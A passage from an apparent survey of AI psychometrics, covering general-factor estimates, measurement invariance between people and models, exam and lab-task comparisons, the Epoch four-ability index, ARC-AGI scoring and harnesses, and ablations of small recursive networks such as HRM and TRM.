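The published shares of variance range from 33 to 90 percent, but much of that range comes from differences in method. Some figures are for principal components, which account for a larger share when there are few tests, and others are for factor models. Burnell and colleagues used rotation, which spreads the common variance over several factors to make them easier to interpret, so their largest factor, at 33 percent, isn't an estimate of a general factor. Kearns's 72 percent is a share of only the common variance.

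The average correlation is a fairer basis for comparing studies. The last column of the table shows how much variance the first component would explain if each study had ten tests, all correlated with each other at that study's average.

| Sample | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Share as published | First component with ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, typical test batteries | – | – | 0.45–0.50 | 40–50% | 51–55% |
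| Kearns, size removed | 4,395 | 19 | 0.48 | – | 53% |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | 33%, 31% and 17% | 60% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 0.64 | 72% of shared variance | 68% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, time trend removed | 19 | 5 | 0.71 | 77% | 74% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | 66% | 76% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 0.75 | 75% | 77% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, all models | 19 | 5 | 0.88 | 90% | 89% |

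The averages for Haznitrama and colleagues and for the last row are calculated from the published loadings and share. On this common basis, most of the samples fall between 60 and 77 percent, above the human figure. Adjusting for size brings the models down to the human level. The remaining differences depend on which models and tests each study included. For example, Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.73 would imply a first component of about 76 percent with ten tests, but its component analysis, which used a wider mix of benchmarks and many estimated scores, gave about 50 percent.

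### Which models, and which tests

The ADeLe Team object to using factor analysis to identify the abilities of AI models. Factor analysis can detect an ability only if the test-takers differ in it. If every model of one generation writes grammatical English, grammar scores will barely vary and no grammar factor will appear, however important grammar is to the models' work. An ability that all the models lack will be missing too. Human abilities have kept much the same structure for decades, so psychologists can treat people as a stable population, but new AI models replace old ones within months, and the factors may change with them.

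They add that psychologists spent decades assembling tests that cover the range of human abilities, whereas AI researchers use whatever benchmarks are available. They cite conflicting results as evidence. Burnell and colleagues found three factors, Ilić and Gignac found one, and Epoch AI found two. They make the same objection to the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose scale can shift whenever new models or benchmarks are added.

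They instead define the abilities in advance. ADeLe rates how much each question demands of 18 abilities, such as attention, reasoning and knowledge of particular sciences, and then estimates the level of demand each model can handle. This lets the team predict whether a model will get a particular question right. On tasks that were new to the method, the accuracy of these predictions for 15 models ranged from about 0.73 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The choice of 18 abilities is a judgement, though the team reports that the initial list matters little as long as researchers test its predictions.

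The disagreement over the number of factors is smaller than it looks. Two of the three correlations between Burnell and colleagues' factors were moderate, so there could be a general factor above them, and Epoch AI's second component was barely distinguishable from noise. But the team's point about missing variation is sound.

Models can have only one to three underlying abilities and still be jagged, because a general factor describes differences between models. The ADeLe Team also consider these two claims inconsistent. But suppose every model is much better at physics than at reading clocks, and the best model at physics is also the best at reading clocks. The two scores could correlate perfectly across models, even though each model would look very uneven to a person.

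The objection about populations is most serious for architecture. All 29 models in Burnell and colleagues' sample and all 39 in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* are transformers. None of the larger studies reports how many of its models are not transformers. Kearns notes that nearly all language models now are. The 64 architectures listed on the leaderboard in that study are presumably software labels that count transformer families, such as Llama and Mistral, separately.

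The thousands of models on the leaderboards may include a few state-space models, but these would have almost no influence on the results, since ten in a sample of 591 would be less than 2 percent. To test whether the general factor extends to other designs, researchers would need enough non-transformers to calculate their correlations and loadings separately and compare them with those of transformers, as psychologists do when they check measurement invariance between groups of people.

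## Whether people and models find the same questions hard

A person and a chatbot with the same total score on a test may have missed quite different questions, in which case their scores don't mean the same thing. Psychologists have methods for detecting such differences between groups of people, and researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI models.

### How to test for measurement invariance

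In symbols, measurement invariance requires that

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

where F is the probability distribution, X the answer, ξ the ability and g the group. If an analyst already knows a test-taker's ability, learning that the test-taker is a machine should not change the prediction.

The usual test of invariance compares a series of factor models. The first requires only that the same questions belong to the same factors in both groups (configural invariance). The second adds equal loadings (weak invariance), and the third adds equal intercepts (strong invariance). If a model fits clearly worse than the one before it, that level of invariance does not hold.

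Analysts can also compare the groups one question at a time. The Rasch model, the simplest form of item response theory, fixes the slope a at 1, so the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. Analysts estimate each question's difficulty separately from people's answers and from models' answers. Each set of estimates has its own zero point, so they line the sets up using anchors, which are questions assumed to be equally hard for both groups. Suppose another question then has a difficulty of 0 for people and 2 for models. A person with an ability of 1 has a 73 percent chance of solving it, compared with 27 percent for a model with the same ability.

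Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should stop giving human tests to AI and develop new tests for it. Publishers calibrate human tests on people, and the scores lose their meaning for other test-takers unless someone recalibrates the test for them. An AI system can get a score even if it lacks the trait that the test measures in people.

Their worked example is a personality item that asks whether the test-taker "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". Among 470 people, the item had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait explained 36 percent of the variance in answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, or about 6 percent of the variance. This is weak evidence about intelligence tests. The 100 runs came from one model and differed only through random word choices, and there is little reason to expect that variation to have the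 same structure as differences between people. GPT-4 also gave the same answer every time to 18 of the 60 items, which the team had to leave out.

Invariance can also fail between two AI models. MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so in a plain average a gain of 10 percentage points in law counts as much as a gain of 58 points in chemistry. A developer could raise a model's total considerably by training it on legal texts, and Sühr and colleagues think calling that a gain in general intelligence would be absurd. But they accept that benchmarks can rank models reliably if the models learned from the same data.

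One reply is that strict invariance often fails between groups of people too. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews a dispute about this in research on cultural values. Christian Welzel, who created a widely used index of such values, thinks strict invariance is too demanding a condition. Meuleman and colleagues answer that ignoring violations distorts conclusions. Welzel's index fails the test across countries, and only one of its parts is comparable between them.

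The violations seem to be much larger in models, at least on questionnaires. Meyer and colleagues, whose results Didenko and colleagues summarise, gave 29 questionnaires to 56 models. Many questionnaires word some items in the opposite direction, so someone consistent who agrees with one kind should disagree with the other. People's average answers to the two kinds were negatively correlated (−0.69 to −0.82), but models' were positively correlated (+0.61 to +0.81), because models that agreed with a statement tended to agree with its opposite. Such response habits explained 81 to 90 percent of the variance in models' answers, compared with 9 to 16 percent in people's.

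*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a similar failure in three models that took a personality inventory. Their answers looked consistent by the usual measure of reliability but did not form the five traits found in people. Models can do better when they imitate particular people. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), personality items grouped as they do in humans in many conditions, though sometimes only after an item or two was removed. Matching groupings are the weakest form of invariance, and the differences between these simulated test-takers came from descriptions of real people.

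A bias toward agreeing does less harm on an ability test, where each question has a right answer, but other biases matter there. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions with the right answers spread evenly over four positions, one Llama model chose A 35 percent of the time and D only 16 percent. Moving a question's right answer from D to A therefore makes the question easier for that model without changing its content.

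### A claim of complete incompatibility

Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, claims that human mental tests can't meaningfully measure language models. Reddy gave models questions from four areas of Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory and marked the answers in two ways. A program checked whether each answer exactly matched the expected one, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether it contained the right idea. On the crystallised ability questions, all eight models in the results scored 100 percent by exact matching but only 25 to 62 percent according to the judge.

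Reddy calculates that the probability of eight models all getting 50 questions right by chance is (1/2⁵⁰)⁸, or about 10⁻¹²⁰, and concludes that the human framework must be invalid. But this assumes that each model had only a 50 percent chance of answering each question correctly. If the chance were 99.9 percent, the probability of eight perfect scores would be 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or 67 percent. Identical perfect scores normally mean that a test is too easy to separate the test-takers, as happened with the leading models on the Mensa puzzles.

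Even the perfect exact-match scores on these questions are doubtful. An answer that matches the expected one exactly should also satisfy a judge looking only for the right idea, yet the judge rejected many such answers. In Reddy's own example, a model names Paris in a full sentence and gets zero for exact matching, not a perfect score. The abstract gives exact-match accuracy on these questions as both near zero and 100 percent. A fault in the marking would explain all this more simply than an incompatibility between brains and transformers.

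The study's IQs, which range from 85.0 to 121.4, are no more dependable. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 121.4 by one formula and 80.7 by another. The higher score ranked it above Gemini 3 Pro, at 115.0, although Gemini 3 Pro did at least as well in all four areas under both ways of marking. Reddy also stresses that the two sets of marks correlated at only 0.175 over 1,800 answers, but within fluid reasoning they correlated at 0.69. These correlations only compare two ways of marking. The study can't show which questions are harder for models than for people, because no people took the test.

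### Exam questions

Exams give better evidence, because many students have already answered the same questions. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave four exams to 21 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5. They used the Rasch model to estimate how hard each question was for the models, then compared that with how hard it was for students.

| Exam | Questions | Rank correlation of difficulty, students and models | All questions: solved by over 90% of models | Hardest third for students: solved by over 90% of models |
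|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% |

On the medical exam, the models did almost as well on the questions that students found hardest as on the other questions. A student has to remember a rare disease after seeing it once or twice, whereas a model may have read about it thousands of times. Difficulty for people and for models matched most closely in mathematics, perhaps because problems with more steps give both more chances to go wrong.

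A ceiling effect explains part of the disagreement. On three quarters of the medical questions, over 90 percent of the 21 models answered correctly, so at most two models got each question wrong. The estimated difficulty of these questions therefore depends on the mistakes of a few weak models and can take only a few values. The SAT data have only three difficulty levels (easy, medium and hard), which also limits how precisely they can agree with any other measure.

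Models rarely failed questions that students found easy. Among the questions that students found easiest, most models failed at most 1.3 percent on any exam. The strange failures that critics of AI IQs describe, such as misreading a clock, therefore don't show up much in written exams. A model with the same total score as a student on these exams has probably answered many questions that the student got wrong and missed some of medium difficulty.

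Li and colleagues also asked the models to predict how hard each question would be for students. The predictions correlated with the students' results at 0.28 on average, and agreed more closely with one another than with the students' results. GPT-5's correlation was 0.34, lower than the older GPT-4.1's 0.44. On average, the models' actual errors matched human difficulty about as well as their predictions did. Li and colleagues conclude that the errors matched less well, which is true of the models that were better at predicting.

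Telling a model to answer like a weak student usually changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. More specific instructions worked far better in an experiment in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which used 15 fraction-subtraction problems that 536 middle-school pupils had solved. The problems draw on five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number, and the instructions for each simulated pupil listed the skills it had and lacked.

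Without the lists, Gemini 3.0 Flash in its reasoning mode ranked the problems by difficulty about as well as chance, with a correlation of 0.24 with the pupils' results. With the lists, the correlation rose to 0.86, and to 0.90 when the mix of skills matched that of the real pupils. This was the strongest case among the eight model configurations. A model that rarely makes mistakes gives almost no information about which problems are harder, while one that lacks the same skill as a pupil fails on the same problems. The experiment shows that a model can imitate human errors on request, but not that it finds the same problems hard as people do when it is answering as well as it can.

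Weaker models may resemble people more closely in which questions they find hard. In an earlier study that Zhou and colleagues cite, GPT-3.5 ranked the difficulty of a set of questions much as people did, with a correlation of 0.87. If so, exam scores become harder to interpret in human terms as models improve.

### What translation does to difficulty

A question's difficulty for models can also change when only the language changes. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested about 100 models on the same 250 school-level mathematics problems in 11 languages and the same 400 MMLU questions in seven. As anchors, they used the quarter of questions whose difficulty rank varied least across languages. They then checked whether each remaining question became easier or harder than its English version, after allowing for some languages being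 harder for models overall.

On average, translation significantly changed the difficulty of 48 percent of the mathematics problems and 32 percent of the MMLU questions. The shares were highest for Swahili, at 63 and 69 percent respectively. For a question that a model had an even chance of solving, translation changed that chance by about 22 percentage points on average, and by about 38 points among the questions with a significant change. Difficulty also shifts when exams for people are translated, for example when a word is rarer in the new language or a topic is less familiar.

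When the same models answered the same mathematics problems in two languages, the problems' difficulty in the two languages correlated at only 0.50 on average. The correlation between students and models on SAT mathematics, 0.39, is not much lower. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and questions.

Changes in individual questions also tend to cancel out in the total score. When Dhar and colleagues chose half the mathematics problems using data from one language, the models' ranking on that half correlated at about 0.95 with their ranking on the full set in another language. A test can therefore rank models consistently even if many of its questions fail an invariance check. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger ones may cope better with translation.

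### Laboratory tasks

Psychologists' laboratory tasks can show why a test-taker fails, because each task compares two conditions that differ in one respect. In the Stroop task, for example, people see the name of a colour printed in a different colour and must name the ink colour. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 13 such tasks to text, gave them to 54 open-weight models and compared the results with published human data.

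| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Stroop accuracy when word and colour agree | 98% | 93% |
| Stroop accuracy when they conflict | 93% | 56% |
| Repeating nine digits forwards | 33% | 75% |
| Repeating three digits backwards | 96% | 61% |
| Wrongly reporting that an ordinary letter matches the one two places back | 7% | 33% |
| Answering questions about a character's false belief | 98% | 77% |

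In most of these tasks, people and models found the same condition harder, which can make models look human, but the sizes of the effects differed greatly. When a word and its colour conflicted, models answered with the word instead of the colour 38 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for people. Models were also much worse than people at repeating just three digits backwards, even though the digits stayed in view. They were better than people at repeating nine digits forwards, because they could copy digits that people had to remember.

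Models also differed from people in judging their own answers. In one task, test-takers could place a low or high bet on each answer, and 37 of the 54 models always placed the same bet. People's confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones better than the models' did.

Larger models scored higher but did not come consistently closer to the human pattern. Hou and colleagues also sorted the tasks into five groups that psychologists use, such as working memory and cognitive control. If models had the same broad abilities as people, a model's score on one memory task should help predict its score on another, beyond what its overall level predicts. Tasks in the same group predicted each other no better than tasks in random groups of the same size. This is only moderate evidence that models' abilities are structured differently, because even among people, a task can show a robust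 average effect without reliably distinguishing individuals.

Differences in format also complicate the comparison. In three of the tasks, including the false-belief task, people had answered the same written questions as the models. In most of the others, the models did not face the time limits people had, or material that people had to remember stayed in view. Only three of the 54 models reasoned before answering, and they were the only ones to beat people at telling true matches from near misses in the letter task. The panel included none of the leading closed models.

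### Pictures, text and memory

Haznitrama and colleagues also compared people with the ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, that took their three neuropsychological tests. Nine people took the text puzzles and eleven took the other two tests.

The first test was a version of Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out the missing cell of a three-by-three grid. The picture version had 140 puzzles with shapes. In the text version, each cell held a string of characters that followed hidden rules, such as growing longer along each row or containing an even number of vowels. People solved 43 percent of the text puzzles when they chose from eight options and 44 percent when they wrote the answer themselves. Other participants had solved 81 percent of the picture puzzles, according to an earlier report by the set's makers.

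Models did better on the text puzzles. GPT-5 solved 54 percent of the multiple-choice text puzzles and 28 percent of the picture puzzles. Grok 4 Fast solved 69 percent of the text puzzles but only 10 percent of the picture puzzles, slightly worse than guessing. The text puzzles aren't translations of the picture puzzles, so the gap could reflect differences in content as well as format. Counting vowels in nine strings, for example, is more tedious for a person than comparing shapes.

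An average score can hide large differences in which questions people and models find hard. In the human figures, a person who solves 81 percent of the picture puzzles and 43 percent of the text puzzles averages 62 percent. A machine with those two scores reversed would have the same average, although it would solve only about half as many picture puzzles as the person. An employer who relied on the average to choose between them for reading floor plans would choose badly half the time.

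The second test measured spatial working memory. The test-taker opens boxes one at a time to find a hidden token, which then moves to a box where it has not yet been. The easy version has eight boxes and one token, and the hard version has twelve boxes and two tokens. The score is

(tokens found / tokens required) × (1 − errors / valid guesses)

where an error means reopening a box known to be empty, opening one that can no longer hold a token, or naming a box that doesn't exist. People averaged 0.90 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of all their moves. They blamed their mistakes on forgetting.

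Models always had the full record. On the easy version, nine of the ten models scored 1.00 when the information was given as text, but scores ranged from 0.00 to 1.00 when it was given as pictures. On the hard picture version, GPT-5 scored 0.63, which rose to 0.99 when the same information also appeared as text. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that models fail at using information they have been given, whereas people have trouble holding it in mind.

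That explanation fits some models better than others. Nearly all the errors that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro made on the hard picture version were moves that the record ruled out. But on the easy version, Grok 4.1 Fast aimed about 51 of its 64 guesses at boxes that didn't exist. It evidently couldn't read the grid, so its low score is weak evidence about its memory or reasoning.

In the third test, Wisconsin card sorting, the test-taker matches cards by a hidden rule, such as colour or shape, and learns only whether each match was right. After five correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning. People scored 0.78 from memory and 0.84 with a record of past moves, a smaller gain than in the box task because the record doesn't contain the rule. More models reached the human range on this test than on the others. When the weaker models failed on picture cards, they had usually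 found the right rule but then stopped following it or went back to one that the feedback had ruled out.

Haznitrama and colleagues also compared which versions of the box and card tests were hardest for each person and model. The rank correlation between any two people was typically about 0.79. Gemini 3 Pro's correlation with people was also 0.79 and GPT-5's was 0.72, but the other eight models' correlations were near zero or negative. With about ten versions to rank, a correlation of 0.72 is compatible with a true value anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 0.9.

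The two models with human-like patterns were also among the strongest, so models could become more like people on these tasks as they improve. Hou and colleagues found evidence of the opposite, though in smaller models. Progress in reading images may matter more than either result suggests. By July 2026 the image-reading versions of GPT-5.6 did as well as the text versions on Tracking AI's unpublished matrix puzzles, so the largest difference between people and models in this experiment may already have shrunk.

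### People and models on four scales

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a single ability score, which works poorly when people are added. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. A version of the index from September 2026 therefore gives every test-taker four ability scores and includes nine tiers of people, from the average person to committees of experts.

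Each benchmark has a difficulty and four loadings, which set how much each ability counts. The expected score is

c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)))

where c is the score from guessing, d the difficulty, the θs the abilities and the a's the loadings. Suppose a person has 2 in puzzle-solving and −1 in science, and a model has the opposite. On a puzzle benchmark that depends only on the first ability, with a loading of 1, a difficulty of 0 and no guessing, the person scores 88 percent and the model 27 percent. On a similar science benchmark, the scores are reversed. No single ability could produce both results, because whoever had more of it would score higher on both.

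In this formula, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The builders also tried a version in which success on a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, so the chances of success on each are multiplied, as in process overlap theory, but the calculation didn't converge. They named each of the four axes after the benchmarks most closely tied to it.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people, late August 2026 |
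|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract and visual puzzles | Probably above the average person, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science, hard mathematics | Above every tier, with a probability of 0.85 to 0.95 |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software and freelance tasks | About level with a skilled generalist |
| Legacy question answering | Older reading and general-knowledge tests | Unknown, since nobody has run these tests on leading models |

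Models' lead over people in science comes in large part from breadth of memory. On a set of questions about hazardous chemistry, experts scored 43 percent and the best model scored 81 percent. Few chemists know the whole field, and they don't need to know it all to do good research. Every model since 2023 ranks above the human tiers on this axis, including models that could do very little scientific work.

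The four-ability version predicts scores far better than a single scale does. It beat the single scale by about 1,000 points, with an uncertainty of 33, on a logarithmic measure of accuracy in leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests how well a statistical model predicts each score from the others. Assumptions about the order of the test-takers contributed only about 107 points, so most of the gain came from the extra axes. Some of the gain probably reflects the inclusion of human tiers and benchmarks that are easy for people, since Epoch AI had found that one number was nearly enough for models alone.

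The human comparisons are less secure than the predictions. Only 6 percent of the cells in the table of test-takers and benchmarks contain a score, and a typical test-taker's four abilities must be estimated from about six scores. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the calculation produced different axes. The researchers therefore required experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists on every ability, and favored solutions in which each new release in a model family improved on the one before. Because of the first assumption, the calculation cannot find an ability at which skilled generalists beat experts.

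Even then, four of ten runs placed the human tiers differently while fitting the scores equally well. In those four runs, the best models were still below the average person on fluid intelligence but close to passing every tier on agentic tasks. It is not yet clear from the data whether models have overtaken the average person on fluid intelligence, and the forecast that they will match experts by spring 2027 depends on which runs are right.

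The index also gives each benchmark the same difficulty and loadings for people as for models. A person and a machine can have different strengths across the four axes, but the index assumes measurement invariance within each axis. Testing that assumption would require people's and models' answers to the same individual questions, and the index uses only overall benchmark scores.

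## Experiments that change the architecture or the training

AI models that differ in design usually also differ in size, training data and developer, so correlations across existing models can't show what the design contributes. Researchers can isolate its effect by changing the design while holding the data and computation fixed. They can also train a model on one skill and measure the others. Much of the work on unusual designs uses ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles small enough to work on with one graphics card, which large language models did badly on for years.

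### ARC-AGI and learning efficiency

An ARC-AGI puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to one or two new grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. Every cell must be right, and the usual scoring allows two attempts.

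François Chollet published the puzzles in 2019 with a definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. By this definition, a chess program that needed millions of practice games may be very skilled without being very intelligent. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the rules draw on ideas that nearly everyone has, such as objects, counting and symmetry, so practice on other puzzles should help only a little. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, similarly defines artificial general intelligence in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

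The percentage of puzzles solved leaves out most of what Chollet's definition of intelligence includes. If two systems each solve half the puzzles, one after training on 1,000 examples and the other after training on a million, they get the same score, although the first is far more intelligent by his definition. This is less of a problem for IQ tests because people of the same age have had roughly similar amounts of experience. ARC Prize publishes the cost per puzzle beside each score, but that cost covers only answering the puzzles, not the training beforehand.

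There are three versions of the test. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has harder puzzles in the same format. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and a list of legal actions, with no rules and no stated goal, and has to discover both by acting. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the test scores each completed level:

(h / a)²

where h is the number of actions in a human baseline and a is the number the AI agent took. An agent that needs 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 1 percent for the level, and one that needs twice the human number gets 25 percent.

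Squaring makes low scores hard to interpret. An agent that finished every level but took 14 times as many actions as a person would score 0.5 percent, and so would one that played at the human level on one game in 200 and failed the rest. The measure comes closer to Chollet's definition than a plain percentage does, because it counts the agent's actions while it learns the game, but it does not account for practice on similar games during training.

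### Current scores, and the software around the model

ARC-AGI-2 is now close to solved. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that this year's winner scored 91.25 percent on the private puzzles, up from 24.03 percent for last year's winner, and that four teams passed 85 percent. The competition systems must run offline on limited hardware.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. *Tycho* (2026) gives the best verified score at launch as 0.51 percent, from Claude Opus 4.6.

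| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

A harness is the software that passes observations to a model and carries out its actions. With ARC Prize's standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The provider adapter also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels.

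The choice of harness can matter more than the choice of model. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that keeping the reasoning and condensing the conversation tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a harness called Schema, which has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33 percent on the public games in the official test and 95.35 percent with Schema. Some of the gain arose because the team reran, with more reasoning, any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result.

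The network's parameters were the same in both cases, so these gains came entirely from memory and procedure. People also do better at puzzles with pencil and paper, but an IQ test fixes what everyone may use. An AI system has no natural boundary of this kind, so its IQ-like score reflects the network and the harness together. Changing the harness can also change how models rank. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 11 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard harness, but no model could beat the score Astra got with the adapter.

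Even the competition entries that rely on a language model add many other components. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. For each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, several copies of an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters write and test small programs, and another agent inspects and revises their answers. For the ARC-AGI-3 games, the agents store confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files. Frieder credits the result to many complementary choices rather than to any single component.

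### How small recursive networks solve puzzles

In June 2025 Sapient, a research lab in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). It has 27 million parameters, about 25,000 times fewer than the language model DeepSeek R1. HRM produces the whole answer grid at once and then revises it, while a language model writes its answer piece by piece, and one wrong piece can make the rest wrong.

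HRM consists of two small networks that its designers compare to slow and fast processes in the brain. The fast network updates its internal numbers twice, the slow one then updates once, and the pair repeats this cycle once. An outer loop feeds the result back in for up to 16 rounds. Each network has four layers, so the signal passes through as many as 384 layers, although the model stores parameters for only eight.

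*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified this design into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has a single two-layer network. It keeps three sets of numbers: the puzzle x, the current answer y, and a scratchpad z for intermediate work. One round goes as follows.

1. The network updates the scratchpad six times, using z ← f(x + y + z).
2. It updates the answer once, using y ← f(y + z). The absence of x signals that the job is now to revise the answer.
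3. It carries out steps 1 and 2 three times in total, which makes 21 passes through the network.

During training, the program compares the answer with the correct grid after each round, adjusts the parameters, and begins the next round from the improved answer and scratchpad. Sixteen rounds make 336 passes through the same two layers.

HRM and the main version of TRM are built from transformer layers, as chatbots are, but differ from chatbots in their recursion, size and training. A second version of TRM replaces attention, the operation that determines which parts of the input a transformer relates to each other, with a fixed set of connections between cells. The next table gives the scores from *Less is More*, with two attempts at each public ARC-AGI puzzle.

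| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Hard Sudoku | Hard mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 37.0% | 4.9% | – | – |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% | – | – |
| Small network, single pass | 27 million | 21.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% | 55.0% | 74.5% |
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% | 74.7% | 85.3% |
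| TRM without attention | 5–19 million | 29.6% | 2.4% | 87.4% | 0% |

Removing attention made TRM the best system on Sudoku but caused it to fail on mazes. Without attention, TRM has to learn a fixed table of connections between cells. The table needs 6,561 entries for the 81 cells of a Sudoku and 810,000 for the 900 cells of a 30-by-30 maze, which is probably too many to learn from a thousand mazes. Attention computes the connections from the contents of the grid, so its parameter count doesn't grow with the grid.

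This architectural change clearly raises one ability and destroys another. Across the three recursive networks, Sudoku and maze scores correlate at −0.72. Including the single-pass network changes the correlation to +0.34, because that network fails at both tasks. Neither figure means much with so few systems, but the reversal shows that the choice of designs can easily create or remove a positive manifold.

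Adding layers to a TRM also lowered its Sudoku score, from 87.4 percent with two layers to 79.5 percent with four. Jolicoeur-Martineau reduced the number of scratchpad updates in the larger network to keep the computation similar. The larger network memorised the thousand training puzzles instead of learning a method that worked on new ones. Scale is the most likely common cause of the general factor among language models, but this result suggests it wouldn't have the same effect among networks that train on a thousand examples.

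### What the ablations found

An ablation is an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system to find out what that part contributes. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* first reports a test on hidden puzzles, in which HRM scored 32 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The developers had reported 41 percent on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. ARC Prize considers the drop from 41 to 32 percent slightly large but not a sign of cheating, because the two sets differ in difficulty and a model that had only memorised the public set would have scored much lower.

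ARC Prize then replaced the two brain-inspired networks with an ordinary transformer of the same size and left the rest of the system unchanged. Without any tuning, the transformer scored within about five points of HRM. With no outer loop, the two scored the same. Both had the same data and parameter count, but HRM used more computation. Some of the five-point gap may therefore come from the extra computation, and the hierarchy itself could contribute almost nothing.

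The outer loop mattered much more. Allowing one revision raised the score by 13 points, and going from one round to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came from using revision during training. A network trained with 16 rounds scored over 15 points higher than one trained without revision, even when both were limited to a single round at test time.

Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, found something similar in TRM. Its accuracy was 38.25 percent after the first recursion step and 40.5 percent after the last, so there was little sign of a long chain of reasoning. Voting added more to the score than the later steps did. The standard procedure gives the network 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, with the colours swapped or the grid rotated, and takes the most common answer. With only the original puzzle, accuracy fell from 40 to 29.25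 percent.

Roye-Azar and colleagues also changed the code number that identifies each puzzle, and accuracy fell from 40 percent to zero. A person solves a new grid by looking at the example pairs first, but HRM and TRM receive only the grid and the code number. They learn what each code number means beforehand, by training on altered copies of that puzzle's examples. Without the right code number, a network is like a person who can't see the examples, so the fall to zero is unsurprising. It does show that these systems can't attempt a new puzzle without further training.

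This also explains why practice on other puzzles helped so little. The developers trained HRM on the examples from the 400 test puzzles and on 560 other puzzles. When ARC Prize removed the other 560, the score fell from 41 to 31 percent, so HRM kept about three quarters of its score when it studied only the examples from the puzzles it had to solve. The test's rules allow this because the examples are meant for learning and the answers stay hidden.

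In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde later trained a small, plain transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card, and it scored about the same as HRM and TRM. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) also cites analyses that attribute HRM's results to repeated processing rather than to its hierarchy. TRM's own ablations, however, suggest that its structure does matter, because merging the answer and the scratchpad cut its Sudoku score from 87.4 to 71.9 percent.

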